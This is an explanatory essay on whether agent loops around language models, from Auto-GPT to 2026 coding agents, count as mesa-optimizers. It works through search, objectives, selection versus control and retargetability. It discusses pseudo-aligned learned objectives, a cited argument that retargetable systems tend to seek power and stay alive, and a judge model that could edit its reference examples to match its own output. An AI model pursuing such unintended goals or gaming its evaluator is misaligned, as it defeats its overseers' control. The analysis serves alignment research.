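# Whether AI agent loops with a written goal are mesa-optimizers

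## What a mesa-optimizer is and how an agent loop works

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine learning model that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*. A meta-optimizer is one level above the training process and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer is a product of that process, one level below. They worried that training could produce such a model unintentionally, and that the model could then pursue an aim nobody had chosen.

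An agent loop is a program, sometimes only a hundred lines long, that calls a language model repeatedly, stores text between calls and carries out the actions the model specifies. Engineers also call it a scaffold or a harness. A person writes a goal, which the program stores and includes in the model's input. The model generates plans, and then another model call or ordinary code rates them against the goal.

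A loop like this nearly fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer, because it looks over options and takes the one that scores highest on a stated objective. But the objective is a sentence in a text file that its owner can read and change, some of the search is ordinary code written by a programmer, and training produced only the language model, not the loop around it. Hubinger and colleagues mostly had in mind a single neural network with both the search and the objective encoded in its parameters. Whether their term also covers an agent loop depends on the details of their wording.

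### The definition and its four clauses

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, policies, plans or similar things for the ones that do best by some objective function, and if the system contains an explicit representation of that function. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through possible parameter settings for a network. Planning algorithms also qualify, including hand-written ones. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that was found by another optimizer, the base optimizer, as it searched for a way to solve its own task.

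Taken apart, that gives four conditions on a mesa-optimizer:

- The search clause: it looks through a space of options.
- The objective clause: it looks for options that score high on an objective, and it has an explicit representation of that objective.
- The location clause: the search and the representation are both within the system.
- The learned clause: a base optimizer found the system, as opposed to a person designing it.

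A system can satisfy only some of the clauses. For example, a chess program with a hand-written search and scoring rule satisfies the search, objective and location clauses but fails the learned clause, so it is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer.

The wording of the definition also varies slightly. In the glossary that accompanies the paper, Hubinger and colleagues require only an "internally-represented objective function", without the word "explicitly". In the main text they concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so whether a borderline case counts may depend on how one reads a single word. Because researchers also see little of what goes on inside a neural network, Hubinger and colleagues expected it to be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

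### Base objective and mesa-objective

In deep learning the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps so that its score improves. The score it works with is the base objective: a loss function (a measure of error) or a reward. Programmers specify the base objective directly, or train a model to supply it. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the finished model uses to choose among its own options, and programmers do not write that one. Training finds it, along with everything else in the model. On the simplifying assumption that the model computes the best policy for its objective, Hubinger and colleagues put the relationship in two lines:

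```
θ*  = argmax over θ of  E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
π_θ = argmax over π of  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and E for an average over the situations the model meets. In the upper line, training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the lower line, the model arrives at its policy by maximizing the mesa-objective, O_mesa, which does not appear in the upper line. Training scores the model's behavior, so mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior on the training data score equally well.

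Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things earn exactly the same reward. Now put the trained agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it reliably goes to the blue door, it is robustly aligned: its objective agrees with the base objective in new surroundings too. If it navigates just as reliably to a red object, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning that the agreement held on the training data and went no further. The skill has carried over and the objective has not. (The agent might also just blunder about, in which case neither has.)

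Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective, which the agent that seeks red things lacks. Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the designers intend. If the designers had wanted the agent to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, including closet doors, outer alignment would fail. An agent that sought doors would then be inner-aligned but still do the wrong thing.

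Hubinger and colleagues use a simple calculation to suggest why training might produce a model that searches rather than one with a bundle of ready-made habits. Suppose the model will face N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training can apply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a model that can itself apply x bits of search uses f(x) of those bits. Training must divide the rest among the N situations, so the total optimization for each is (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the fraction shrinks but x does not, which favors search in varied environments. They call this a toy model that rests on many questionable simplifications. They also thought that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and left open whether later ones would.

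### Internal structure, not behavior

On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, which training has optimized for low error but which generally do no optimizing themselves. They allow that anything can be described by the objective its behavior appears to serve, which they call its behavioral objective, but for a bottle cap this is just behaving like a bottle cap.

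Evan Hubinger defended this choice in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and that researchers can say little about the internals of networks, so a behavioral definition might be easier to work with. Hubinger agreed with both observations but replied that behavior during training cannot distinguish between models that will act very differently afterwards. He gave a variant of the maze example in which small training mazes have a green arrow at the exit, and larger mazes encountered later have the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that pursues the arrow and a model that pursues the exit behave identically until the mazes change. Before then, only their internals distinguish them, so he wanted a definition that refers to internals.

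Applying such a definition requires knowing the system's mechanism, which is hard to determine for a bare neural network. In an agent loop, much of the mechanism is code that anyone can read, though the language model it calls remains just as opaque.

In deep learning, Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that itself implements an optimization process, and they warn against reading it as a smaller agent that has emerged inside the network. In an agent loop, the network is only one component of a larger program, so the question "is it a mesa-optimizer?" can be asked of the language model or of the whole program, and the answers may differ.

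### A minimal agent loop

Stripped down, an agent loop with a written goal looks like this (the record starts empty):

```
1. goal   = read the goal text from a file
2. plans  = proposer(goal, record)
3. scores = scorer(goal, plan), for each plan
4. best   = the plan with the highest score
5. result = carry out best
6. add best and result to record
7. return to step 2, unless the goal is met
```

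The proposer is normally a call to a language model. The program pastes the goal text and the record of earlier steps into a prompt, and the model returns several candidate plans. The scorer may be another model call, told to rate a plan against the goal text, or a plain program that computes a number.

OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, gives the example goal of getting a home page's "time to interactive", the wait before a visitor can use it, below one second. The proposer might return three plans: compress the images, load a script later, or drop a font. A model acting as the scorer would read each plan and estimate how much it would help, while a program could build a copy of the page for each plan and time all three. Step 4 is a line of code either way. The loop then makes the change, adds the new loading time to the record and starts again.

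None of this alters the language model. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, describes a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. It does not normally count code that changes the model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training on new examples). The minimal loop keeps whatever it accumulates as text. If someone replaces the sentence in the goal file, the same code and model start working on something else.

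### From Auto-GPT to coding agents

Loops of this form became popular in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer based in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT on March 30; it kept the agent's name, role and list of goals in a settings file. Meanwhile, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, was trying to automate an entire startup company (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*), and his prototype became BabyAGI. According to Nakajima's notes to *babyagi* (2023), the pared-down version had 105 lines of working code. The user types an objective into a configuration file or on the command line. An endless loop then takes the first task from a list, sends it to a language model with the objective, and stores the result. Further calls to the model add new tasks and reorder the list in light of the objective.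 The original BabyAGI only wrote out its answers, but other developers soon made versions that acted on the internet.

Also that April, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google described "generative agents", twenty-five characters in a simulated town. Each character was a loop around a language model that stored experiences as sentences, drew conclusions from them and wrote plans for the day. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a blog post from the first weeks of excitement over Auto-GPT, noted that the new agents "take goals as input, in English", and suggested that this might make parts of alignment easier.

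The coding agents of 2026 follow the same outline, but less of it is spelled out in code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer it is running on and the user's request. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a request to run a command, or a final message, which ends the turn. If the reply is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This basic loop has no separate scorer, so if the model compares possible actions, it does so while generating its reply.

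Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival product, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, three phases that blend together and repeat. Anthropic calls the layer around the model the "agentic harness". This layer provides the tools and manages the model's input. Users keep lasting instructions in a text file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads in every session, and the model saves its own notes in a separate file.

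An agent loop does have a scorer when the user sets an explicit goal. Anthropic's `/goal` command takes a written completion condition of up to 4,000 characters. When the working model finishes a turn, the harness normally sends the condition and the conversation so far to a separate, smaller model. That model returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason, and after a "not yet met" the reason guides the next turn. The smaller model cannot run commands or open files, so its verdict is based only on what is already in the conversation. Codex has a similar mode, and OpenAI describes its goal text as "both the starting prompt and the completion criteria". OpenAI advises users to name one objective and one stopping condition, and to define the commands or artifacts that prove progress.

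Unlike the scorer in the minimal loop, which ranks rival plans before one is carried out, the evaluator in Claude Code checks work already done against the goal. Users can still ask for a comparison of rival solutions. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner give a sample prompt for an agent that looks for new bug reports every hour. For each bug it fixes, the agent is to explore three solutions in parallel copies of the code and have a judge review them.

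## Whether the loop searches

The minimal loop seems to meet the search clause in steps 2 to 4, where it generates several plans, scores them and keeps the best. Suppose the goal text is "book the cheapest refundable train arriving before noon", and the proposer returns four plans:

| Plan | Price | If cancelled | Arrival | Verdict of a faithful scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €40 | full refund | 11:30 | best: the cheapest that qualifies |
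| B | €29 | voucher only | 11:50 | fails: a voucher is not a refund |
| C | €75 | full refund | 9:00 | qualifies, but costs more than A |
| D | €35 | no refund | 10:30 | fails: not refundable |

A faithful scorer, which applies the goal text as written, picks A, but would pick B if the user deleted the word "refundable". A careless scorer might mistake the voucher for a refund and pick B. That loop would book the wrong ticket, but it would still have searched, because the clause concerns only the procedure.

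One way to measure how much selection the choice involves is to count bits. As Abram Demski explains in *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky measured optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Each halving of the space is one bit. If all four plans were equally likely beforehand, choosing one of them supplies log2(4) = 2 bits of selection. Choosing from eight equally likely plans would supply 3 bits, and choosing from 1,024 would supply 10. If the proposer would have suggested A half the time anyway, choosing A supplies only log2(2) = 1 bit.

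The scorer's two bits are a small part of the selection, because the proposer had already narrowed the options from almost anything a language model could write to four plausible journeys. The scorer can't pick a train that the proposer left out. Still, Hubinger and colleagues set no minimum size for a search, so a loop with a proposer and a scorer meets the search clause. But many real agents have no step where the code compares plans.

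### Four kinds of loop

| Loop | What it does with alternatives | Does its code meet the search clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | samples n plans, scores them all, keeps the best | yes, outright |
| Reflexion | makes an attempt and, if it fails, notes a lesson and tries again | only over time |
| BabyAGI | keeps a list of tasks and reorders it as it goes | only over time, and weakly |
| ReAct | proposes one action and takes it | no |

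Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of best-of-n in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. An agent can generate several candidate actions at every step and have a judge pick one, or it can carry out the whole task several times and have a judge pick the best run. They prefer whole runs, because an agent that chooses step by step can get stuck on a difficult route when an easier one was available. In both versions, all the alternatives exist before the judge chooses among them.

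Reflexion works on one attempt at a time. In the version that *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses as a baseline, a separate model call reads the transcript of a failed attempt and writes a reflection of at most five sentences, which the program adds to the instructions for a fresh second attempt. The version in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) keeps a few lessons, for example five, of up to about twenty words each. Over a series of attempts, such a loop looks through options and tests each one, but it stops at the first that passes and never ranks them. Claude Code's goal mode, which sends the model back to work until a written condition holds, works in much the same way.

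BabyAGI ranks its tasks against the objective, but most of them are parts of one plan rather than alternatives. For the train, it might list "find the timetable", "check the refund rules" and "compare fares", all of which need doing. Moving one to the top only delays the others. BabyAGI rejects a task only if it keeps ranking newer ones higher and never gets to it.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) calls ReAct the standard single-agent loop. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, using whatever tools it has. The basic Codex loop works the same way. Given the train task, the model might look up the timetable, open the page for plan A and book it. The code around the model never has more than one candidate action at a time, so its selection supplies log2(1) = 0 bits.

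So if anything compares A with C, the network does. It might do so while computing its next word, or in text it writes before acting, such as "C is refundable too, but costs more". The code doesn't make it do either. The network may name A only because tickets like A usually followed requests like this one in its training data.

### Selection and control

Whether trying again amounts to a search depends partly on whether the agent can discard a failed attempt. Suppose it books plan D, finds that the booking is non-refundable, makes a note of this and then books plan A. It now has the right ticket but has lost €35.

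Demski separates two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final output matters. For example, an algorithm might test thousands of settings for a neural network and return the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world. The missile corrects its course as readings come in, but it can't fly the route twice, and each correction changes what it can do next. Bits of optimization are also harder to count for a controller, because its alternatives never exist and whoever is counting has to decide what else it could have done.

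In response to Hubinger and colleagues, Demski pointed out that their definition covers selection but not control. Under this definition, a missile that models where its target is going is not an optimizer if it computes its course from a formula instead of searching. Demski was not convinced that the definition should exclude such systems, because a powerful controller might do severe harm by pursuing the wrong thing, even without any internal search.

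The minimal loop combines selection and control. Steps 2 to 4 are selection. Step 5 carries out the chosen plan, and it is one move in a control process because every later round starts from the plan's results. Chess programs have the same structure. They choose each move by searching through many, and each move they play affects the rest of the game. Demski considers this the best known way to build a very powerful controller. However, the search is only as good as its model of the world. The scorer rates a description of plan B, so the traveler could end up with a bad plan if that description gets the railway's refund policy wrong.

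A ReAct loop is a controller with no selection in its code, but the setting can bring it closer to selection. A coding agent that works in a disposable copy of a project can try a fix, run the tests and delete the copy if they fail. An agent booking a train on a live account can't discard its attempts this way, and ten parallel runs could buy ten tickets. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that their method needs several runs from the same starting state, and that runs sharing an email account or a shopping cart may interfere with one another.

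Demski was unsure how deep the distinction between selection and control goes. He suggested that they may be two ways of analyzing a system more than two kinds of system, and that a chess program is best viewed in both ways.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022) draws the line by when the optimizing happens. A direct optimizer works out its response on the spot, by evaluating options for the situation in front of it. An amortized optimizer has learned, from many examples of problems with good solutions, a function that goes straight from a problem to an answer. The learning is expensive, but it spreads its cost over many cheap uses, hence the name. A commenter who found Millidge's own equations confusing proposed a simpler pair, roughly as follows:

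```
direct:     g(x) = argmin over y in A of  L(y)

amortized:  g(x) = f(x; φ*)
            φ*   = argmin over φ of  E[ L(y, f(x; φ)) ]
```

Here x is the situation, g(x) is the system's response, A is the set of options it can examine, and L is a loss, where lower is better. A direct optimizer minimizes L every time it responds. For an amortized optimizer, training minimizes L beforehand over a set of example pairs (x, y) and produces the parameters φ*. At run time the system only evaluates f.

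Language models are mostly amortized on this account, and planning programs are direct. The strongest planners combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, runs a new search for each move, but it uses learned networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. An agent loop with a scorer is a similar hybrid. The proposer is amortized, while rating the plans and keeping the best is direct. If the scorer is a model call, each rating is also amortized, and only the comparison between ratings is direct. The loop still counts as search, just as AlphaGo's does with learned evaluations. One commenter on Millidge's post expected people to build such optimizers outside the network, "in the style of AutoGPT".

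The distinction mattered to Millidge because the two kinds of optimizer may fail in different ways. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can arrive at behavior quite unlike anything it did before, while an amortized one tends to stay near its training data. How far a best-of-n loop can move from its model's usual behavior depends on n and on the number of steps. If the n plans are independent samples, keeping the best one makes any given plan at most n times as likely as under the model alone. With four samples, the loop chooses a plan that the model proposes once in a million tries at most four times in a million. But the factor multiplies at every step, so over ten steps a particular sequence of plans can become up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely, which is 20 bits.

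Some commenters doubted that direct and amortized optimization are distinct. One, replying to the summary post *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”* (2023), pointed out that a language model at temperature 0 also takes a maximum over options, since it always picks the most probable next word. But the model ranks words by probability, whereas the loop's scorer ranks plans by how well they serve the goal. The same commenter noted that a system could learn a direct optimization algorithm from data, so an amortized optimizer might contain a direct one. The summary treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

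Another commenter asked Millidge how to classify optimization done by writing a program to solve the problem. The question is practical because coding agents can write such programs. In a ReAct loop, the model could write a script that downloads every fare, filters out the non-refundable ones and sorts the rest by price. The script would then compare the trains, possibly thousands of them, while the loop's own code compares nothing and the network need not compare them either.

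Others objected to the reassurance that Millidge drew from the distinction. Millidge had argued that current networks, which compute each output in a fixed number of steps, are poorly suited to running a powerful search internally. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Another argued that almost anything can be described as modeling a distribution, so describing a system this way does not make it safer. This commenter also expected developers to build models that optimize more directly, for the same reasons that they are trying to build very capable AI. Another worry was that developers with plenty of computation would use much of it to generate more training examples, and that an amortized system would learn any harmful solutions among them.

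A direct optimizer searches, as a mesa-optimizer does, but only a mesa-optimizer has to be learned. One reader of the summary thought the two sounded almost exactly alike, which is right as far as searching goes.

### Does the comparison do real work?

A loop can meet the search clause even if searching barely improves its results. If the first plan is nearly always the best one, scoring three more rarely helps. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on how much search helps, because they changed the loop while keeping the same model.

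Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested an agent on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks such as editing documents and changing settings. With GPT-5, the agent succeeded on 62.6% of tasks when it ran once, and on 69.9% when a judge compared summaries of all ten runs together and picked the best. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, success rose from 49.8% to 60.2%. The gain depended heavily on how the runs were judged. When a different judge scored each GPT-5 Mini run separately from 1 to 5, and the program kept the highest-scoring run, success was only 50.4%. Ten runs also took far more computation than one, and a single run did better when the total number of steps was small.

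*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) shows even more dependence on the judge. It took stored runs of 14 tasks, where 22.9% of the runs had succeeded, and had various judges choose among them. Given ten runs to choose from, the best judge reached 45.5%, while GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than taking a single run. Picking one run out of ten is always log2(10), or about 3.3 bits of selection, so a loop with a bad judge searches as much as a loop with a good one, but for the wrong thing. The best judge roughly doubled the success rate, which is only about one bit toward the goal, and GPT-5.2's choices contributed slightly less than zero.

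Comparing plans before acting on them has a weaker record. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), a planner that wrote a single plan beat one that used beam search, which develops several partial plans at once and keeps the most promising. The margin was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points across three models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On text adventure games with GPT-4o, the single plan succeeded 40.0% of the time and beam search 25.0%. These models were old and fairly weak, and beam search did slightly better on one measure in a third set of tasks. Still, rating unfinished plans requires predicting their outcomes, which judging completed runs does not.

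Loops can also differ greatly in performance for reasons other than search. Starace tested three loops with five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, and found that a single model's scores differed by up to 28 percentage points between loops. None of the loops ranks rival plans. One was ReAct, one wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one added a "rater" that reviewed progress and could request revisions. The ReAct loop also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

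A more direct test is to give the same model different search strategies. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine learning problems, all with GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. Agents were scored on how much they improved the result, with 1 meaning an improvement across the metric's whole range. The most elaborate agent, which keeps a tree of possible solutions and extends the most promising branch, averaged 0.193. A greedy agent, which keeps a change only if the result improves, averaged 0.192, and another tree-search agent came last.

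The greedy agent did well where many small edits helped, and broader searches did better where few edits helped. An agent that started greedily and branched out when it got stuck beat all six. Greedy search is still search, since each new version has to beat the old one, so the near-tie is little evidence about how an agent would do without comparing versions at all.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, went further in removing the outer search. They used 29 machine learning competitions, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 and a budget of 24 hours. Each attempt was a session in which the model wrote and ran its own code. The outer program then decided what the next attempt should build on, using one of four rules:

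- Chain: always continue from the latest attempt.
- Greedy: continue from the attempt with the best validation score, measured on data held back from training.
- UCB1: favor attempts with good scores, but give a bonus to those that the program has seldom built on.
- Best-of-N: start from scratch every time.

No rule did significantly better than another. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Ignoring the scores when deciding what to build on, as Chain does, lowered performance little or not at all. However, under all four rules the program submitted the attempt with the best validation score, so the experiment tested whether the program should steer the search, not whether it should compare the results at the end. Under Best-of-N, the attempt with the best validation score was, on average,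 6.8 percentile points worse than the best attempt available.

They then dropped the outer steering and let the model work in one long session, reminding it of the remaining time whenever it stopped. This won medals in a larger share of competitions than any of the four rules did, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points. Brilliantov and colleagues found from the session records that the model typically built one general solution and spent the rest of its time trying changes to it, reusing its earlier code and results. Early on it worked on every part of the solution, and later it concentrated on raising the score. With the much smaller model Gemma 4 31B, an elaborate tree-search program did better on average than the single session, though within the margin of error. For strong models at least, much of the search now takes place inside the session, where the model decides what to try next, runs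 it and reads the score.

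## Whether a written goal is an explicitly represented objective

An objective function takes an option and returns a score. The sentence "book the cheapest refundable train arriving before noon" takes nothing and returns nothing. Give it and the four tickets to a computer with no language model, and no ticket comes out on top. The sentence ranks tickets only together with the model that reads it, so the loop's scoring function has several inputs:

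```
score = S(plan | goal text, context, weights)
```

The user writes the goal text. The context is the rest of the scorer's prompt, such as the record of earlier steps. The weights are the model's parameters, which training has already fixed. The objective clause requires an explicit representation of an objective function. The goal text might meet this requirement, or S might, or possibly neither does.

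A written goal could count as an explicitly represented objective even though it doesn't run by itself, since a formula on paper also needs someone to work it out and a line of Python needs an interpreter. But Python's interpreter follows a published specification, while a language model's reading of a sentence depends on billions of weights. If the goal is to book the cheapest train, the sentence doesn't specify whether to count the taxi fare from a station on the edge of town. The sentence alone therefore doesn't fix the ranking of trains, and two models could book different ones.

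"Risks from Learned Optimization" identifies an optimizer's objective as the one "actively being used" by the optimizer. S, the function that scores plans, meets this condition because the minimal loop uses it to keep the highest-scoring plan. It is less clear whether S is "explicitly" represented, because anyone can read the goal text and the context, but not what the weights contribute to the score.

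It seems most accurate to call S the objective and the goal text an explicit parameter of it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a comparable arrangement inside a single network, in which a mesa-optimizer learns about the base objective as part of its world model and its own objective then comes to "point to" that information. Such a mesa-optimizer need not store the whole objective in its parameters, because it can look up parts of it in its surroundings on each run. A scorer that applies whatever the goal file contains works similarly. Its weights supply a general disposition to follow the text, and the text supplies the content. If that disposition is reliable, the loop has an explicitly represented objective in all but the strictest sense. If the weights or the context override the text, the written goal is explicit but isn't the objective.

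### A program, a model or no scorer

How much the sentence matters depends on what does the scoring. In autoresearch, a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, a program computes the score. A coding agent edits the code that trains a small language model and tries to make the result better. In Karpathy's announcement, which Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces, each trial is a complete training run of exactly five minutes, and the agent accumulates changes to the code as it finds settings that lower the validation loss. The measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits that the trained model would need to encode each byte of a text held back from training:

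```
bits per byte = ( sum over tokens of −log2 p(token) ) / ( bytes in the text )
```

Tokens are the word fragments that the model predicts, and p(token) is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that needs 9,500 bits to encode a 10,000-byte text scores 0.95, and lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. The code that computes the score is in a file that the agent is not supposed to edit.

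The function is about as explicit as an objective gets, because it is a short piece of code whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how a language model reads English. Autoresearch also has an English file, which the human edits and which mostly steers the proposer. According to Data Science Dojo's *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the file covers what to explore, what constraints to respect and how to handle edge cases. Karpathy suggested comparing the research progress of different prompts, which makes sense only because the measure stays the same when the prompt changes.

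The language model still plays some part in the scoring. Code computes the validation score, but in Data Science Dojo's account the agent reads that score and the peak memory use from the log, and keeps the change if the score improved. If the agent ever rejected a small improvement because it used too much memory, the criterion in use would include a trade-off that isn't in the scoring code.

When a model does the scoring, much more depends on its weights. In *The Evaluator-Optimizer Loop*, Phoenix describes a model rating ten paragraphs for "brand voice" on a scale of 1 to 10, with only a rubric. The scores reflect the model's general idea of good writing, which may not be the company's. Phoenix recommends adding examples of the writing the company wants and asking the judge whether the current best text or a new challenger is closer to them. The challenger replaces the current best if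 it wins more than half of the comparisons.

Phoenix is writing from practice and reports no measurements, but its advice makes sense in terms of S. A bare rubric leaves most of the criterion to the weights, and examples move some of it into text that people can read and change. Phoenix also wants the examples to be read-only while the loop is optimizing, because a model that can edit them may adjust them to match its output. The objective would still be explicit, but it would not stay fixed long enough to be used for selection.

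Many loops, including the basic Codex loop, have no separate scorer. The model goes straight from its prompt to an action:

```
action ~ p(action | goal text, context, weights)
```

The inputs are the same as those of S, but the output is the probability of writing something, not a rating of how well it would serve the goal. The goal text is then an instruction, and the code contains no objective function. The network may build one internally after reading the instruction, but the text file isn't evidence either way.

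Claude Code's goal mode is an intermediate case. Its evaluator's verdicts make a very coarse score, though the reward in the maze example was even coarser, with only two values. A score this coarse can separate success from failure but can't rank the plans that succeed. If the condition is "a refundable ticket arriving before noon is booked", plans A and C both pass, and the cheaper one scores no higher.

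### Changing, rewording and deleting the goal

For a model scorer, experiments can show how far the text controls the ranking. The simplest keep the four tickets fixed and vary only the goal text g that the scorer reads. Let c(g) be the plan that gets the highest score:

```
c(g) = argmax over plans of S(plan | g, context, weights)

change:      c("earliest refundable train arriving before noon")    = C
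paraphrase:  c("lowest fare with money back, arriving by midday")   = A
deletion:    c("")  = whatever the context and weights favor
```

Changing "cheapest" to "earliest" should move the choice from A to C, the €75 ticket that arrives at 9:00. If the loop still picks A, the word "cheapest" did not determine its original choice. Unusual goals test this better than sensible ones. Almost nobody asks for the most expensive refundable ticket, so a model that books by habit would probably choose the wrong one, while a model that applies the written goal would again pick C.

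Paraphrasing the goal should not change the choice. If the scorer ranks the tickets differently for two sentences that mean the same thing, it is responding to particular words, and the meaning of the sentence is not its objective. Language models usually involve some randomness, so a single run is weak evidence. If a loop picks A in 90 of 100 runs with the original sentence, a drop to 88 with a paraphrase could easily be chance, but a drop to 50 could not.

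Deleting the goal is harder to interpret. A model can still return scores when the goal text is blank, and these show what the context and weights contribute by themselves. If the loop still picks A, the model may simply favor cheap refundable tickets, or the record of earlier steps may mention that the traveler is short of money. But this doesn't show that the written goal had no effect before it was deleted, because the goal and the default could each have been enough to select A. Changing the goal avoids this problem because the new text and the default then favor different tickets.

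The minimal loop also gives the goal text to both the proposer and the scorer, so either may be responsible when the choice changes. An experimenter can separate their effects by showing the text to the proposer and withholding it from the scorer. If the loop does just as well, the scorer didn't need the text, which instead affected the result by changing which plans the proposer wrote. The scorer's stated objective would then be a poor explanation of how the plan was selected.

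### Retargetability

Changing the goal and observing what the loop chooses tests whether the loop is retargetable. Retargetability matters in a debate about search inside neural networks. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) describes general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. Such a process is retargetable because someone can give it a different goal. His example is A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that accepts any start and end point on a map. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it also looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and can treat each as a smaller problem of the same kind.

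In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed using this property for alignment by finding the search process inside a trained network and setting its target directly. That would require far better tools for reading networks than existed then. By contrast, changing the target of an agent loop's outer search only requires editing the written goal.

However, retargeting the scorer may not be enough. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a system might choose the best of ten plans, or even a million, but "most of the action" could still be in which plans it generated. In the train loop, suppose the scorer reads "earliest" but the proposer still reads "cheapest", and each of the proposer's four drafts has an independent one-in-ten chance of being plan C. The drafts will include C only 1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34% of the time. Otherwise, even a perfect scorer can't choose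 C.

Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But it is fast because of specialized shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win, which would be useless for collecting pawns. A language model can propose plans for a much wider range of goals, but it may also draft better plans for some goals than for others. The change test should therefore measure how well the loop pursues the new goal, as well as whether it detects the change.

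In the same discussion, one commenter raised a harder question for the objective clause. The commenter imagined a system that keeps writing new problems for a search subroutine to solve, and doubted that it was a mesa-optimizer, asking "what would its mesa objective be?" If the subroutine accepts any goal, no particular goal seems to belong to it. Wentworth answered that the relevant goal is the one in the "outermost call", since the others are subproblems the system sets itself along the way.

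This suits agent loops well. In BabyAGI, the user's objective is the outermost goal, and it stays fixed during a run while the task list changes. The loop has no permanent objective across users, but the definition doesn't require an objective to last longer than a run.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the idea a formal definition. They write p(X | θ) for the probability that a decision-maker chooses an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. In the simplest version, it is retargetable from X to Y if a single rearrangement φ of the parameter reverses every preference for X:

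```
for every θ:  if p(X | θ) > p(Y | θ),  then p(X | φ·θ) < p(Y | φ·θ)
```

In the train example, θ is the goal text, X contains only plan A, Y contains only plan C, and φ swaps the words "cheapest" and "earliest". A scorer that follows the goal text satisfies the condition, but one that books A regardless of the text does not. Turner and Tadepalli mostly apply the definition to training, where θ is a reward function and changing it means training a new policy. They use it to argue that retargetable systems tend to choose from larger sets of outcomes, and so to stay alive and keep their options open.

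Their condition is weaker than the change test. If a loop ignores the goal text and picks one of the four tickets at random, and Y is now the set of plans B, C and D, the probability of A is always 1/4 and the probability of Y is always 3/4. No goal text makes A more likely than Y, so no preference needs reversing, and the loop counts as retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call their own example of a random chooser trivially retargetable. A scorer that picks the earliest ticket when asked for the cheapest, and the cheapest when asked for the earliest, would also count as retargetable. For the text to represent an objective, the objective has to change with the text in the way a reader would expect from the words.

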